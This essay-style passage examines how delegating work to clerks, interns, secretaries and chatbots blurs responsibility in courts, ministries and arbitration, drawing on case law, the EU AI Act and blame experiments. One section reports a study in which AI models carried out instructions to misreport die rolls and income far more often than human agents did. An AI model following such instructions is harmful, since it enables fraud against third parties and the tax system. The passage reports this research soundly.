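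In 1943 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that ministers must personally make the decisions the law assigns to them. The UK Supreme Court's *R v Adams (Northern Ireland)* (2020) quotes Lord Greene's explanation that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them". Greene added that a minister who left an important matter to somebody too junior would have to answer for it in Parliament.

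Under the *Carltona* principle, as Illingworth explains in *Medieval institutions*, an official acts as the minister's "alter ego", so the official's decision is legally the minister's own. This differs from delegation in the usual legal sense. A British minister can be responsible for a decision without having heard of it, and the official who made it can lawfully stay hidden.

Parliament can require a minister to decide personally, although the requirement may not be obvious. In July 1973 the government detained the Irish republican politician Gerry Adams without trial. A junior minister signed the order, as the legislation allowed, but the power to make it arose only "where it appears to the Secretary of State" that a person was involved in terrorism. Adams tried to escape twice and received prison sentences for both attempts.

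In 2020 the Supreme Court held that the Secretary of State should have considered the case personally, and quashed the convictions. Lord Kerr looked at the wording and structure of the legislation and at how serious the consequences were for the detainee. He also pointed out that a later Secretary of State had personally considered every such order, so the workload was manageable.

The government knew about the weakness by July 1974, when one of its lawyers advised that a court would probably require the Secretary of State to consider the order personally. Adams learned of this advice in October 2009, after it had become public under the rules for releasing old government papers. He had always known who signed the order, but he couldn't tell from the signature whether the Secretary of State had considered it.

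Parliament passed provisions in 2023 designed to reverse the ruling's effect, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Richard Ekins' research plays pivotal role in Troubles legislation reform*. The government said in May 2026 that new legislation would put it "beyond doubt" that *Carltona* applied to such detention orders, according to Parallel Parliament's *Supreme Court Dillon Judgment* (2026).

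Whether *Carltona* also covers software is unsettled. Sales (2025), a justice of the UK Supreme Court, warns in the lecture *AI and Public Law* that a minister's power does not necessarily extend to an automated system just because it extends to officials. AI that merely helps an active human decision-maker may raise little difficulty. Sales suggests that using it could be lawful if the human can show meaningful oversight, has the authority and competence to change the decision, and has considered all the relevant data. English courts have already ruled against a Home Secretary who acted as a "rubber stamp" for other people's advice.

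An official who signs an aide's half-page summary of a chatbot's answer could easily fail that test, but the person affected would have trouble proving it. In judicial review, where an English court examines whether an official acted lawfully, the court ordinarily hears no witnesses and doesn't order disclosure of documents. It relies on a "duty of candour", under which the public body must fully explain the relevant facts. Officials who don't know that an aide used AI can be completely candid without mentioning it.

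### A tax letter that nobody had decided to send

Joseph Pintarich, an Australian taxpayer, owed about A$1.16 million, including roughly A$335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the tax office to cancel the interest. After speaking to both of them, a tax officer typed details into a computer template, which produced a letter in the name of a deputy commissioner. In the letter, dated December 2014, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. A bank saw the letter and lent Pintarich money, and he paid the full sum by the deadline. The tax office later pursued him for most of the interest.

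The officer said he hadn't read the letter before it went out and couldn't explain how the sentence about interest had got into it. He had meant only to give Pintarich time to pay the tax while the office considered the interest. He also wrongly thought he lacked the authority to cancel that much interest.

Pintarich lost by two to one in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), although all three judges agreed that the natural reading of the letter favoured him. The majority held that a decision needs both "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" and an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, so there was no decision to cancel it. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that Australia's highest court declined to hear a further appeal.

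Justice Duncan Kerr dissented because he thought officials shouldn't be able to disown what looks like a decision by pointing to what they were thinking. He saw no difference between this case and one where an officer dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake and signs it without checking. He also thought it was becoming outdated to expect a human mental process behind every decision. Australia's business names law, for example, already lets a computer program make decisions that count as the agency's own. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases were unlikely to be common, which Kerr doubted.

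Kerr seems to have the better argument where, as here, a member of the public relied on an official letter and had no reason to suspect a mistake. The majority's rule lets an agency benefit from its own inattention, because the less thought anyone gave to a letter, the easier it is to disown. The result also contrasts oddly with *Morgan*. The tax office won by relying on an officer's evidence about his own thinking, while the stockyard agents in *Morgan* were not allowed to question the Secretary about much the same thing. The cases come from different countries and raise different legal questions, but in both the official was the only good source of evidence and the government won.

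A judge probably couldn't rely on *Pintarich* to disown an order. Kerr noted that a court order that doesn't express what the judge intended is still a decision until someone corrects it or overturns it on appeal.

Australian courts have been stricter about officials who control what reaches a minister. Daly's *Personal Ministerial Powers, Delegation and Soft Law* discusses a 2023 case about a power that the law gave to the immigration minister personally. The minister could replace a tribunal's ruling with one more favourable to a migrant if the minister thought this was in the public interest. An earlier minister had told officials to pass on only the requests they found exceptional. The High Court held that officials had gone too far, because by refusing to pass requests on, they made a judgement that belonged to the minister. The same reasoning would presumably apply if they had used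 software to filter the requests. It wouldn't apply to most screening by clerks, because no statute reserves that work to the judge personally.

### Why lawyers can't blame the paralegal

Lawyers work under clearer supervision rules. Most American states base these on the American Bar Association's model rules, which require a lawyer to make reasonable efforts to ensure that an assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own professional duties. A lawyer is also responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and failed to act. A paralegal's mistake is therefore not automatically the lawyer's misconduct under the supervision rules. But a lawyer who signs a filing in federal court separately certifies, after reasonable inquiry, that its legal arguments are sound. A lawyer who signed without looking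 up the cases can't easily claim to have made that inquiry.

Senator Grassley wants to hold judges to the same standard as lawyers. In an October 2025 speech published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, he argued that a lawyer can't excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal or a junior colleague, and that judges likewise put their names on their orders. He said it "ultimately doesn't matter" which member of staff caused the errors in two judges' orders. He listed penalties that lawyers had faced for misusing AI, including fines, removal from cases and referral for professional discipline. He added that a magistrate judge had publicly criticised a lawyer for using AI in a case assigned to one of those two judges.

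Grassley is right that a clerk's mistake doesn't excuse the judge, but the cause matters for preventing the next mistake. An intern who never saw a written ban needs a different remedy from a clerk whose drafts nobody compares with the case file. Grassley's comparison also leaves out a difference in enforcement. When a lawyer files a brief with invented cases, the judge in the case can demand an explanation and impose a penalty that week. When a judge issues an order with invented cases, the lawyers can point out the errors and appeal, but they can't make the judge explain how the errors got there. The two judges explained themselves after a senator wrote to them, but few litigants can get a senator to do that.

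### What the EU's AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act gives duties to the institutions that use certain AI systems, but it doesn't change who answers for a judgment. Most of these duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those meant for use "by a judicial authority or on their behalf" to help it research and interpret the facts and the law and apply the law to a particular case (European Union, 2024). Systems used in a similar way in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, also count.

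The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explains that wording such as "on their behalf" covers outside organisations to which a public authority delegates its work. A law clerk who uses a tool for a judge is more naturally seen as part of the judicial authority itself than as someone acting on its behalf. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the draft excludes tools used by lawyers who appear in court, since those lawyers don't act for the court.

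Purely ancillary tasks aren't high-risk, and the European Commission gives examples of where it would draw the line:

| Tool | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Anonymises judgments or checks that someone has paid the court fee | No |
| Improves the style of a judgment that a judge has drafted | No |
| Searches a case-law database by keyword | No |
| Reads the facts of a case, picks precedents and suggests how they apply | Yes |
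| Drafts the reasoning of a judgment | Yes |
| Recommends whether a case is admissible, with later review by court staff | Yes |

The last example is sensible. The Commission doesn't accept that having a human reviewer makes a tool low-risk, and the evidence on how well people catch AI errors supports that caution. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and a court could read the Act differently.

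The classification depends on the purpose for which the provider intends the system. The intern's chatbot is likely to fall outside the high-risk category, because the company behind a general chatbot may not have intended it for judicial work. The Act partly addresses this, since an organisation that puts a general-purpose system to a high-risk use can take on the provider's heavier duties. But it is hard to see how this would work if the court doesn't know that an intern has used the chatbot this way.

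A court that uses a high-risk system must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The system's design must let those people understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard its output. If the court controls the system's automatically generated logs, it must keep them for at least six months.

These duties apply to the operator only through the court. In the late-delivery example, nobody both sees the chatbot's answer and has authority over the case. A court with an approved tool could comply by training a clerk and giving that clerk the power to reject the tool's output, or by having the judge examine the output directly. Naming the judge as overseer would not be enough if the judge sees only the finished draft. An intern who uses a private account is largely outside this arrangement, because the court can't assign an overseer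 to a tool it doesn't know about.

An amendment that took effect in July 2026 also gives courts more time. It postponed the duties for this kind of high-risk system from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the date given in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from datalawgy, adds that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any event.

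Since February 2025, organisations have had to work on their staff's "AI literacy", meaning the knowledge to use AI sensibly. This is the duty that affects operators most directly. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment kept it as an "obligation of means", so a court must try to improve its staff's AI literacy but doesn't have to guarantee the result.

### Does undivided responsibility make signers careful?

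A signature shows who is responsible, but accountability in Bovens's sense also requires an explanation that others can question and the possibility of consequences. Judge Wingate was clearly responsible for the faulty Mississippi order, but he took it off the public docket and refused to explain it to the state. The appeals court later removed him from the case without seeing what the clerk had asked the AI tool.

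There is a good argument for keeping all the responsibility with the signer. The judge controls the clerk's work and so is best placed to prevent mistakes. If the law let judges share the blame with their clerks, judges would have less reason to check the work and a ready excuse for mistakes. Litigants would also have to find out who did what in chambers before they could complain.

Sole responsibility gives a judge more reason to check an order than responsibility shared with a clerk, but it may not be enough. Suppose that two hours of checking reduces the chance of a serious error by ten percentage points, and that the repairs and embarrassment after a public error would be as bad for the judge as 100 hours of extra work. If every error came to light, checking would save the judge an expected ten hours. If only one in twenty did, it would save half an hour, and a judge who cared only about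 the personal consequences would skip it. Splitting the blame equally with the clerk would reduce the saving to a quarter of an hour. Most judges presumably check because they want to get the case right, which this rough calculation leaves out.

A harsher penalty could make up for errors rarely being discovered. If one error in twenty came to light, the loss to the judge would have to be 400 hours instead of 100 before the check was worthwhile. But the available penalties are limited. Litigants can't sue American judges for damages over their judicial acts. Federal judges like Neals and Wingate hold office for life, and only Congress can remove them, by impeachment. Councils of fellow judges can reprimand a judge or temporarily stop assigning the judge new cases, but they dismiss complaints that merely attack the merits of a ruling. They might not dismiss a complaint that a judge had concealed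 how an order went wrong.

Officials usually face few personal consequences either. When a court annuls an official's decision, the agency has to make it again or pay. Ministers answer to Parliament, as Greene said, but Parliament is unlikely to hear that an aide used a chatbot. The AI Act lets each member state decide how far its public authorities can be fined, and a court would pay any fine with public money.

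Much heavier penalties would be risky, because judges who could lose their jobs over an honest mistake might start ruling to please whoever investigates mistakes. Making detection more likely would be safer. A court could store its clerks' AI logs under seal and let an appeals court open them when an order contains something that isn't in the case file.

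## Do intermediaries weaken responsibility and blame?

The law mostly holds the signer responsible for a decision, but people don't always assign blame the same way. Economists and psychologists have studied this in small experiments where one person can act badly through another. Some experiments measure how people behave when they have an intermediary, and others measure whom onlookers punish afterwards.

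### Acting badly through someone else

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired another participant to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when hired agents made the decision, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to pick the agents who shared the least, so they could get a selfish result without asking for one. Similarly, a judge could avoid awkward points without giving any improper instructions by repeatedly hiring clerks whose memos never raised them.

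Onlookers also seem to be more lenient when someone acts through an intermediary. In a game from *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)* (Coffman, 2011), the first player could split $10 with a poorer player, or sell the right to split it to an intermediary, who could not refuse. A fourth player watched and could reduce the first player's earnings. When the first player kept the $10, the fourth player took away $5.22 on average. When the first player sold the right for $10, which also left the poorer player with nothing, the average was $4.30.

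That is a reduction of about 18% for using an intermediary who had no say. Coffman found no reliable difference in a variant about taking money instead of keeping it, so the effect isn't universal.

The effect was much larger when the intermediary had a real choice. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) put students in groups of four with 20 points to divide. A fair split gave everyone 5 points, and an unfair one gave the first two players 9 each and the other two 1 each. The first player could choose a split or make the second player choose. One of the other two players could then pay a point to take up to seven points from the rest of the group.

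| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from first player | Points taken from second player |
|---|---|---|
| First player chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| First player delegated, second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| First player delegated to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

First players took advantage of this by delegating more often when punishment was possible (56%) than when it was not (17%). Delegating earned them 5.93 points on average, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for choosing the unfair one.

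Delegating the choice to a die, which picked the unfair split 40% of the time, shifted less of the blame than delegating it to a person. If people see an AI tool as more like a die than a colleague, a judge who uses a chatbot directly would keep more of the blame for a bad order than a judge whose clerk uses one.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose measuring each person's responsibility by how much their action raised the probability of the bad outcome. This measure predicted punishment better than the alternatives they tested, which were based on outcomes or intentions. Suppose outsiders think a judge's order has a 10% chance of containing a serious error. They learn that the judge gave the research to an intern, which raises the chance to 20%, and that the intern then made the error, which raises it to 100%. The judge caused 10 of the 90 points of increase, so by this measure the judge bears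 11% of the responsibility and the intern bears the rest. If the intern had been so badly trained that giving them the work raised the chance to 55%, the judge's share would be half.

But onlookers may also blame people who had very little choice. Grossman and Oexl tested an arrangement in which using the intermediary ruled out a fair outcome. According to *Delegating to a Powerless Intermediary*, onlookers still punished people who chose selfishly through the intermediary less than those who did so directly, and punished the intermediary more. *Does Delegation Undermine Accountability?* also reports that people can evade blame by delegating to powerless intermediaries.

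### What it feels like to pass on an order

The sense of agency is the feeling of being the one who causes an action. Psychologists often measure it indirectly, because people may say they feel responsible when they only think they should. The time between an action and its result seems shorter to people when they act voluntarily, so a longer estimate suggests a weaker sense of agency.

*Only giving orders?* (Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard, 2018) used this method with 36 women in groups of three. Each group had a commander, an agent, and a person who received mildly painful electric shocks. Each shock earned the person responsible for it €0.05. A tone followed each of the agent's key presses. Agents estimated the gap between key press and tone at 437 milliseconds on average when they chose freely whether to give a shock, and at 487 when they followed orders. Commanders estimated it at 477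 when they gave the orders, almost the same as the 475 when they only watched an agent choose.

By this measure, the agent's sense of agency fell and the commander did not gain it. However, commanders rated their own responsibility at 81.5%, compared with 41% for agents under orders and 89% for agents who chose freely. Part of the gap in the time estimates may have arisen because commanders in this experiment spoke their orders instead of pressing a key.

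An operator in an oversight chain is often between the person who decides and the one who acts. Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022), in *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, studied people in that position by having participants pass the experimenter's orders to someone who gave shocks. In both of their studies, participants rated their responsibility at about 56% when passing on orders, compared with 81% in one study and 76% in the other when they decided for themselves what to order. Time estimates, used only in the second study, did not differ between the two roles.

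Twelve of the 40 participants in the first study said they had deliberately disobeyed orders as intermediaries, ten of them to spare the other person. In the second study, commanders who felt more responsible tended to order fewer shocks, though this is only a correlation.

An intern who sends a chatbot's answer to a clerk is passing information up the hierarchy, not an order down it, so these experiments don't show that interns feel less responsible for what they send. It wouldn't be surprising if they did, especially if they expect the clerk to check it.

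### When the agent is a machine

Delegating to a machine can make dishonesty easier if the person doesn't have to spell it out. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), participants saw ten die rolls and earned as many cents as they reported for each. When they reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they had to write explicit rules for a machine, about 50% when they picked example data to train it, and only about 15% when they set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

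The last figure partly reflects a strict definition, which counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch away from accuracy as cheating to some degree. But the pattern held when the researchers looked at the reported numbers instead.

They also had participants write instructions in ordinary language, as people do for a clerk or a chatbot. About a quarter asked for some cheating. In the die-roll game, they asked for no more cheating from machines than from people, and in a second game about declaring income for tax, they intended only slightly more from machines. Human and AI agents differed more in how often they complied. Human agents carried out roughly 25–40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although refusing cost them money, while the AI models carried out about 60% in the tax game and 95% in the die-roll game. Those models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old,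 so the figures may not describe current ones.

One argument in favour of intermediaries is that an aide told to invent support for a minister's policy may refuse. A minister who goes straight to a chatbot loses that check. But the check works only if the aide recognises the request as improper. If a judge says "find authority for denying this motion" and the intern types the same words into a chatbot, the memo may be one-sided even though neither of them asked for that. Köbis and colleagues didn't test such a chain, and they say future research should look at teams of people and machines.

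Delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found that it made people more prosocial in a game where a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that participants let a language model make about 41% of their decisions when others couldn't tell, but that payoffs didn't fall. So the effect probably depends on whether the machine gives people a new way to be selfish.

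### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected. Much of the discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice for that situation.

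The intern in the late-delivery example is the person nearest to the chatbot, but doesn't perfectly fit Elish's idea. The intern had more control over the output than anybody else in chambers and could have looked up the five cases. The idea would fit better if the intern had no training, only an hour to do the work, and no way to tell that a sixth case was missing.

Some experiments support the idea that blame moves from a machine to the person working with it. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) described a bank's lending team that had made a harmful mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The description didn't make clear which member had caused it. Across four studies with about 1,800 participants, people rated the human's responsibility 7 to 14 points higher out of 100 when the teammate was an AI than when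 it was another person. This happened even when participants imagined themselves as the human. They seemed to see the AI as less autonomous, which accounted for the shift.

Other findings are mixed. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes one study in which people blamed the automated member of a driving team less when both drivers made an error, and another in which they blamed automated drivers more. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025), people who followed selfish advice seemed more responsible when the advice came from AI rather than a person, but onlookers didn't punish them more. People could therefore blame a clerk more for trusting a chatbot than for trusting a colleague, without punishing the clerk more.

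Elish's claim is reasonably well supported where one person works with one machine. For junior operators the support is indirect, because the experiment on lending teams included no boss, and the games with powerless intermediaries included no AI. Each set of experiments makes it plausible that an intern would absorb too much blame, but it is a guess that the two effects would add up.

### Can several people be fully responsible?

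The political theorist Dennis Thompson, who named the problem of many hands in 1980, thought it hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for a decision that many officials shaped. Holding only the person at the top responsible can mean blaming someone who couldn't have known what went wrong, while blaming the whole organisation lets every individual avoid blame. Thompson preferred to judge each official by their own contribution, allowing for excuses such as ignorance or compulsion. On this view, advisers can be responsible even when somebody else made the final decision.

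Responsibility need not be a fixed amount that people divide, although the problem looks worse if it is. If a clerk and a judge each had a duty to look up a citation and neither did, the judge's failure doesn't make the clerk's any smaller. Compensation is different, since two people who owe it for a $1,000 loss don't owe $2,000 between them.

The experiments fit this reply fairly well. In the 2018 study by Caspar and colleagues, the average ratings of commanders and of agents under orders added up to more than 120%. In Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegation moved punishment from one player to the other but didn't reduce the total. The first two players together lost 5.02 points when the first player chose the unfair split and 5.27 when the second player chose it after delegation.

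However, the reply concerns how responsible people are, and they may feel less responsible than that. A clerk can be fully to blame for an unchecked citation even though he skipped the check because the judge was going to read the draft.

### Who escapes and who absorbs the blame

The onlookers in these games generally knew who had done what, but the people affected by a court order usually don't, and they can't blame a clerk they have never heard of. So as long as the assistant stays hidden, the signer is likely to take nearly all the public blame, including for mistakes that even a careful signer would have missed.

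This can change once the signer reveals the assistant's part, as the two US judges did when they attributed the AI use in their orders to an intern and a law clerk. The signer is then most likely to escape blame if the assistant seems to have had a free choice and the instructions were vague or nobody outside has seen them. Delegation that looks routine also helps the signer. On Bartling and Fischbacher's measure, blame would shift back to the signer if there were evidence of careless delegation, such as giving an untrained intern a difficult question and no reviewer.

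Junior people are most likely to be blamed when onlookers know what they did but not what constrained them. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) used a story in which an AI system tells a person to make money and the person decides to hack banks, and a version with the roles reversed. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking. The intern who typed the question could easily be blamed in the same way. Confidentiality also makes it hard for court staff to defend themselves, so the judge's account may be the only one.

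The two errors can also occur together. A senator or an appeals court may hold the judge responsible while the judge privately dismisses an intern who was following a common practice in chambers. Neither would necessarily learn of the other's mistake.

### How far do small games apply to judges?

Participants in the main version of *Shifting the Blame* earned about 23 Swiss francs, and the most anyone could earn from the ten die rolls was 60 cents. Results from experiments with small stakes can still be useful. Köbis and colleagues cite earlier research in which behaviour in the die-roll task predicted fare-dodging and deceptive sales practices.

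The lack of reputations is a bigger problem. In a ten-round version of Bartling and Fischbacher's game, delegation rose from 53% of decisions in the first half to 66% in the second, and onlookers didn't learn to punish it more. But the players were anonymous and their groups changed every round, whereas a judge is known by name and faces the same lawyers for years. The judge has more to lose from blame and so a stronger motive to shift it, but lawyers and colleagues would also remember a judge who blamed the clerk every time.

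The games also mostly involve people who know they are doing something selfish or harmful. A judge who signs a clerk's draft containing an invented case wanted a correct order but didn't check the draft carefully enough. Onlookers may judge carelessness differently from greed, so the results don't show that judges can avoid two-thirds of the blame by delegating, as the first players did. The participants were mostly ordinary members of the public or students, and none ran a courtroom, so the results are probably a better guide to how the public reacts to a judge's explanation than to how judges behave.

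## Which disclosure rules for human assistants have worked?

People can't judge an assistant's part in a decision if they don't know there was an assistant. The obvious remedy is outward disclosure, in which the decision-maker says who helped and perhaps how. Arbitration institutions, some courts and scientific journals have required this for human assistants for years.

A disclosure rule works if people comply with it, others can detect violations, and it changes how decision-makers use their assistants as well as what they write on a form. It must also not make the practice harder to see. For example, an arbitrator who has to name a secretary could instead ask a junior colleague for "a quick note" and name nobody.

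That last test is hard to apply, because an institution's statistics can look the same whether a rule succeeds or fails. Suppose 30 of every 100 tribunals had an assistant before a rule, and 15 name one afterwards. The other 15 may now be doing their own work, or they may still have helpers but no longer call them secretaries.

Disclosure rules also differ in whether they require the decision-maker to name the assistant, describe the assistant's tasks, or get the parties' consent. In the Yukos case, for example, Russia knew the assistant's name but not what he did.

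### What arbitration institutions require

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) in Paris long dealt with secretaries only in guidance. Its *Note to Parties and Arbitral Tribunals on the Conduct of Arbitration*, in the version in force from January 2021, required a tribunal to send the parties the proposed secretary's CV and a declaration of independence. If any party objected, the tribunal could not make the appointment.

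In June 2026 the ICC included tribunal secretaries in its binding rules for the first time. Aceris Law's *Key Changes in the 2026 ICC Arbitration Rules* (2026) quotes the new Article 44, which holds secretaries to the same independence, impartiality and confidentiality requirements as arbitrators. But the article only requires the tribunal to consult the parties before appointing a secretary. The section on secretaries in the accompanying guidance, ICC (2026), no longer includes the earlier sentence about objections.

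Lawyers already disagree about what this means. Pinsent Masons' *How the ICC’s 2026 rules formalise tribunal secretary role* says that the parties have a veto, though neither the quoted article nor the new guidance gives them one. In *New ICC Rules of Arbitration enhance efficiency, clarity and usability*, the president of the ICC's arbitration court, Salomon (2026), describes the article as incorporating current practice, which may be why some lawyers assume that the veto survived. On a plain reading, the ICC now requires the secretary to be named but does not require the parties' consent.

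Under Article 14A of the London Court of International Arbitration's rules (LCIA, 2020), a tribunal can use a secretary only if the parties agree to the person, the tasks and any hourly rate. The tribunal needs their agreement again before it gives the secretary extra tasks or raises the rate. A party that doesn't object within a reasonable time counts as having agreed.

| | ICC guidance, 2021 | ICC rules and guidance, 2026 | LCIA rules, 2020 |
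|---|---|---|---|
| Do the parties learn who the secretary will be? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Can one party block the appointment? | Yes | Not stated | Yes, by objecting in time |
| Must the parties agree to the tasks? | No | No | Yes |
| Who pays for the secretary's work? | The arbitrators | The arbitrators | The parties, at a rate they have agreed |

Both versions of the ICC's guidance list tasks a secretary may do, including legal research, attending deliberations, and drafting procedural orders and the factual parts of an award. These are only examples, and the tribunal doesn't have to tell the parties which tasks its secretary will do. The 2026 version keeps the ban on delegating decisions but drops an older ban on relying on a secretary for "any of the essential duties of an arbitrator".

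Other institutions fall between these positions. The American Arbitration Association's international division (AAA-ICDR) requires every party's agreement under guidelines that took effect in December 2022. According to Pinsent Masons, tribunals in Stockholm must consult the parties about the secretary's tasks, while Hong Kong and Singapore rely more on supervision by the institution.

Many of these rules resemble the *Young ICCA Guide on Arbitral Secretaries* (2014), which a task force of younger practitioners wrote for the International Council for Commercial Arbitration. In introducing the guide, ICCA acknowledges that most tribunals' secretaries do much more than administration. The guide concentrates on transparency, the parties' consent and cost, according to Bird & Bird's *LCIA updates its guidelines on the role of the Tribunal Secretary*. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Different Strokes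 for Different Folks* (2014) explains that the task force drew on surveys from 2012 and 2013. The guide's influence is difficult to measure because it was meant to record existing good practice, and many tribunals that follow it today may have worked that way before it was written.

### Did arbitrators change what they do?

The ICC's rules on secretaries seem to have adapted to practice more than they changed it. The ICC's 2012 guidance stressed administrative work and the arbitrators' duty to draft decisions themselves. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Miss Moneypenny vs the Fourth Musketeer* (2013) compared this with a survey in which 70% of respondents said secretaries drafted procedural orders and the non-substantive parts of awards. Another 10% said secretaries drafted substantive parts. The ICC's later guidance expressly permits most of what the 70% described.

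Some practitioners wanted stricter limits. The law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner surveyed lawyers, arbitrators and companies for BLP's *International Arbitration Survey 2015* (2015). Only 40% thought it appropriate for a secretary to draft the non-substantive parts of an award, and 10% thought so for the substantive parts. Most (76%) wanted appointments to require the consent of all parties. These figures are rough because the survey had 58 responses, mostly from the firm's own contacts. They also measure opinions about what secretaries should do, so they can't show whether anyone's behaviour changed.

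The LCIA publishes the number of secretaries appointed, which comes closer to showing what tribunals do in practice. Tribunals used a secretary in 15% of LCIA arbitrations in 2023 and in under 20% in 2024, according to Linklaters' *LCIA casework report 2023* and *LCIA 2024 casework report*. A 2012 survey by Queen Mary University of London, which BLP cites, put the figure for international arbitration generally at 35%.

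The comparison is weak evidence that strict consent rules halve the use of secretaries. Many LCIA cases have a single arbitrator, who is less likely to want a secretary, and more than two-thirds of the secretary appointments in 2024 were for three-member tribunals. Three-member tribunals made up 52% of all tribunals in 2021, according to Shoosmiths' *LCIA 2021 Annual Casework Report published*. If the share was similar in 2024, about a quarter of them had a secretary, which is closer to the 2012 figure of 35%. The 2012 figure also came from respondents' experience rather than an institution's records.

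Some of the remaining difference could be the effect of Article 14A, and some could be due to arbitrators getting help without appointing a secretary. The LCIA's count can't separate the two. It also doesn't show what the appointed secretaries did, so it is unknown whether Article 14A changed how work was divided inside tribunals.

Arbitrators probably comply well with the formal steps, because doing so helps protect their awards. A party that has agreed to let the secretary draft the background chapters can hardly challenge the award on that ground later. Detection of breaches is much worse, because an arbitrator who goes beyond the agreed tasks does so in private, and only the arbitrators and a secretary who depends on them for work know about it. In the LCIA case *P v Q*, the chairman's request came to light only because of a misdirected email.

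### Who pays affects what the parties can see

Payment rules affect both detection and conduct. The ICC requires arbitrators to pay the secretary themselves and prohibits any separate fee arrangement with the parties. This spares the parties an extra bill, but it also deprives them of the kind of evidence that alerted Russia in the Yukos case.

At the LCIA, a secretary's fees are part of the costs of the arbitration. If the parties have agreed to a rate of £100 an hour and the fees come to £12,000, they can work out that the secretary worked 120 hours. That doesn't show what the secretary did, but 120 hours would be a lot for someone whose agreed tasks were booking rooms and keeping the file. In BLP's survey, 78% of respondents wanted complete transparency about how secretaries spend their time, but neither institution's rules expressly require an account of it.

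The ICC's arrangement may also encourage delegation. Its arbitrators' fees depend on the amount in dispute, not on the hours they work. An ICC arbitrator who pays a secretary £100 an hour for 100 hours of work gives up £10,000 and gains 100 hours for other cases. LCIA arbitrators charge by the hour (LCIA, *2021 Annual Casework Report*, 2022), so one who charges £400 an hour and hands over the same work gives up £40,000. Arbitrators have reputations to protect and may not think this way, but the ICC has removed the better record of delegation even though its arbitrators have more to gain financially from delegating.

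### Naming, describing and asking

Naming a secretary lets the parties check for conflicts of interest, even if they know nothing about the secretary's tasks. For example, a party can find out from the CV if the proposed secretary used to work for the other side's law firm. The ICC may publish secretaries' names and nationalities for cases registered since 2021, unless a party objects. But it doesn't publish the parties' names alongside them, so outsiders can learn little more than who often serves as a secretary.

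If a tribunal describes its secretary's tasks, the parties can compare later evidence with that description. When the tribunal has said that the secretary will only do research, a large bill or a stray draft suggests a breach, whereas the bill alone would be ambiguous. But the description doesn't have to mention software, and "legal research" can mean reading in a library or asking a chatbot.

Consent is probably weaker than it looks, though it should be the strongest requirement because it comes before the work and lets a party refuse. The parties are about to ask these arbitrators for a favourable ruling, so few will want to begin by rejecting the person the chairman has chosen. The LCIA also changed its procedure so that silence counts as approval, a change that Linklaters' *Changes afoot for tribunal secretaries at the LCIA* dates to October 2017. The LCIA explained that this stops a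 party from obstructing the case by not replying. It also makes the number of approvals a poor measure of how many parties thought about the question.

The LCIA introduced its requirements together, so researchers can't measure the effect of each one from the arbitration evidence. The case for disclosing an assistant's tasks rests mainly on disputes like Yukos.

### Courts that put the clerk's name on the judgment

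Swiss and Dutch courts routinely name their clerks. The law governing Switzerland's Federal Supreme Court gives its clerks an advisory voice in decisions and has them draft judgments under a judge's responsibility. A clerk signs the judgment with the presiding judge. Readers can therefore learn roughly what Swiss clerks do from the statute and which clerk was involved from the judgment, but the clerk's involvement doesn't depend on the parties' consent.

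Rules that require documents to name the clerks who worked on them do very well on compliance and detection, because a missing name is visible on the document. They have less effect on conduct, since Holvast found that Dutch assistants could still have considerable influence. Naming clerks has not kept them out of the reasoning, but that was probably never its purpose, since Swiss law explicitly provides for clerks to take part.

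Because a clerk's name appears on every judgment, readers can't use it to tell whether the judge dictated a particular judgment or skimmed one that the clerk wrote. To show this, the court would have to describe the assistant's work in each case, as the LCIA requires tribunals to do in advance.

American federal court opinions don't normally name clerks, and Judges Neals and Wingate didn't name the staff members behind their faulty orders even when they explained the orders. In Switzerland, readers would have had a clerk's name from the day of the judgment, but they wouldn't have learned the more important fact that somebody had used a chatbot.

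Naming assistants does not explain every difference between these systems, because a court can treat a career assistant as a public participant more easily than it can a recent graduate.

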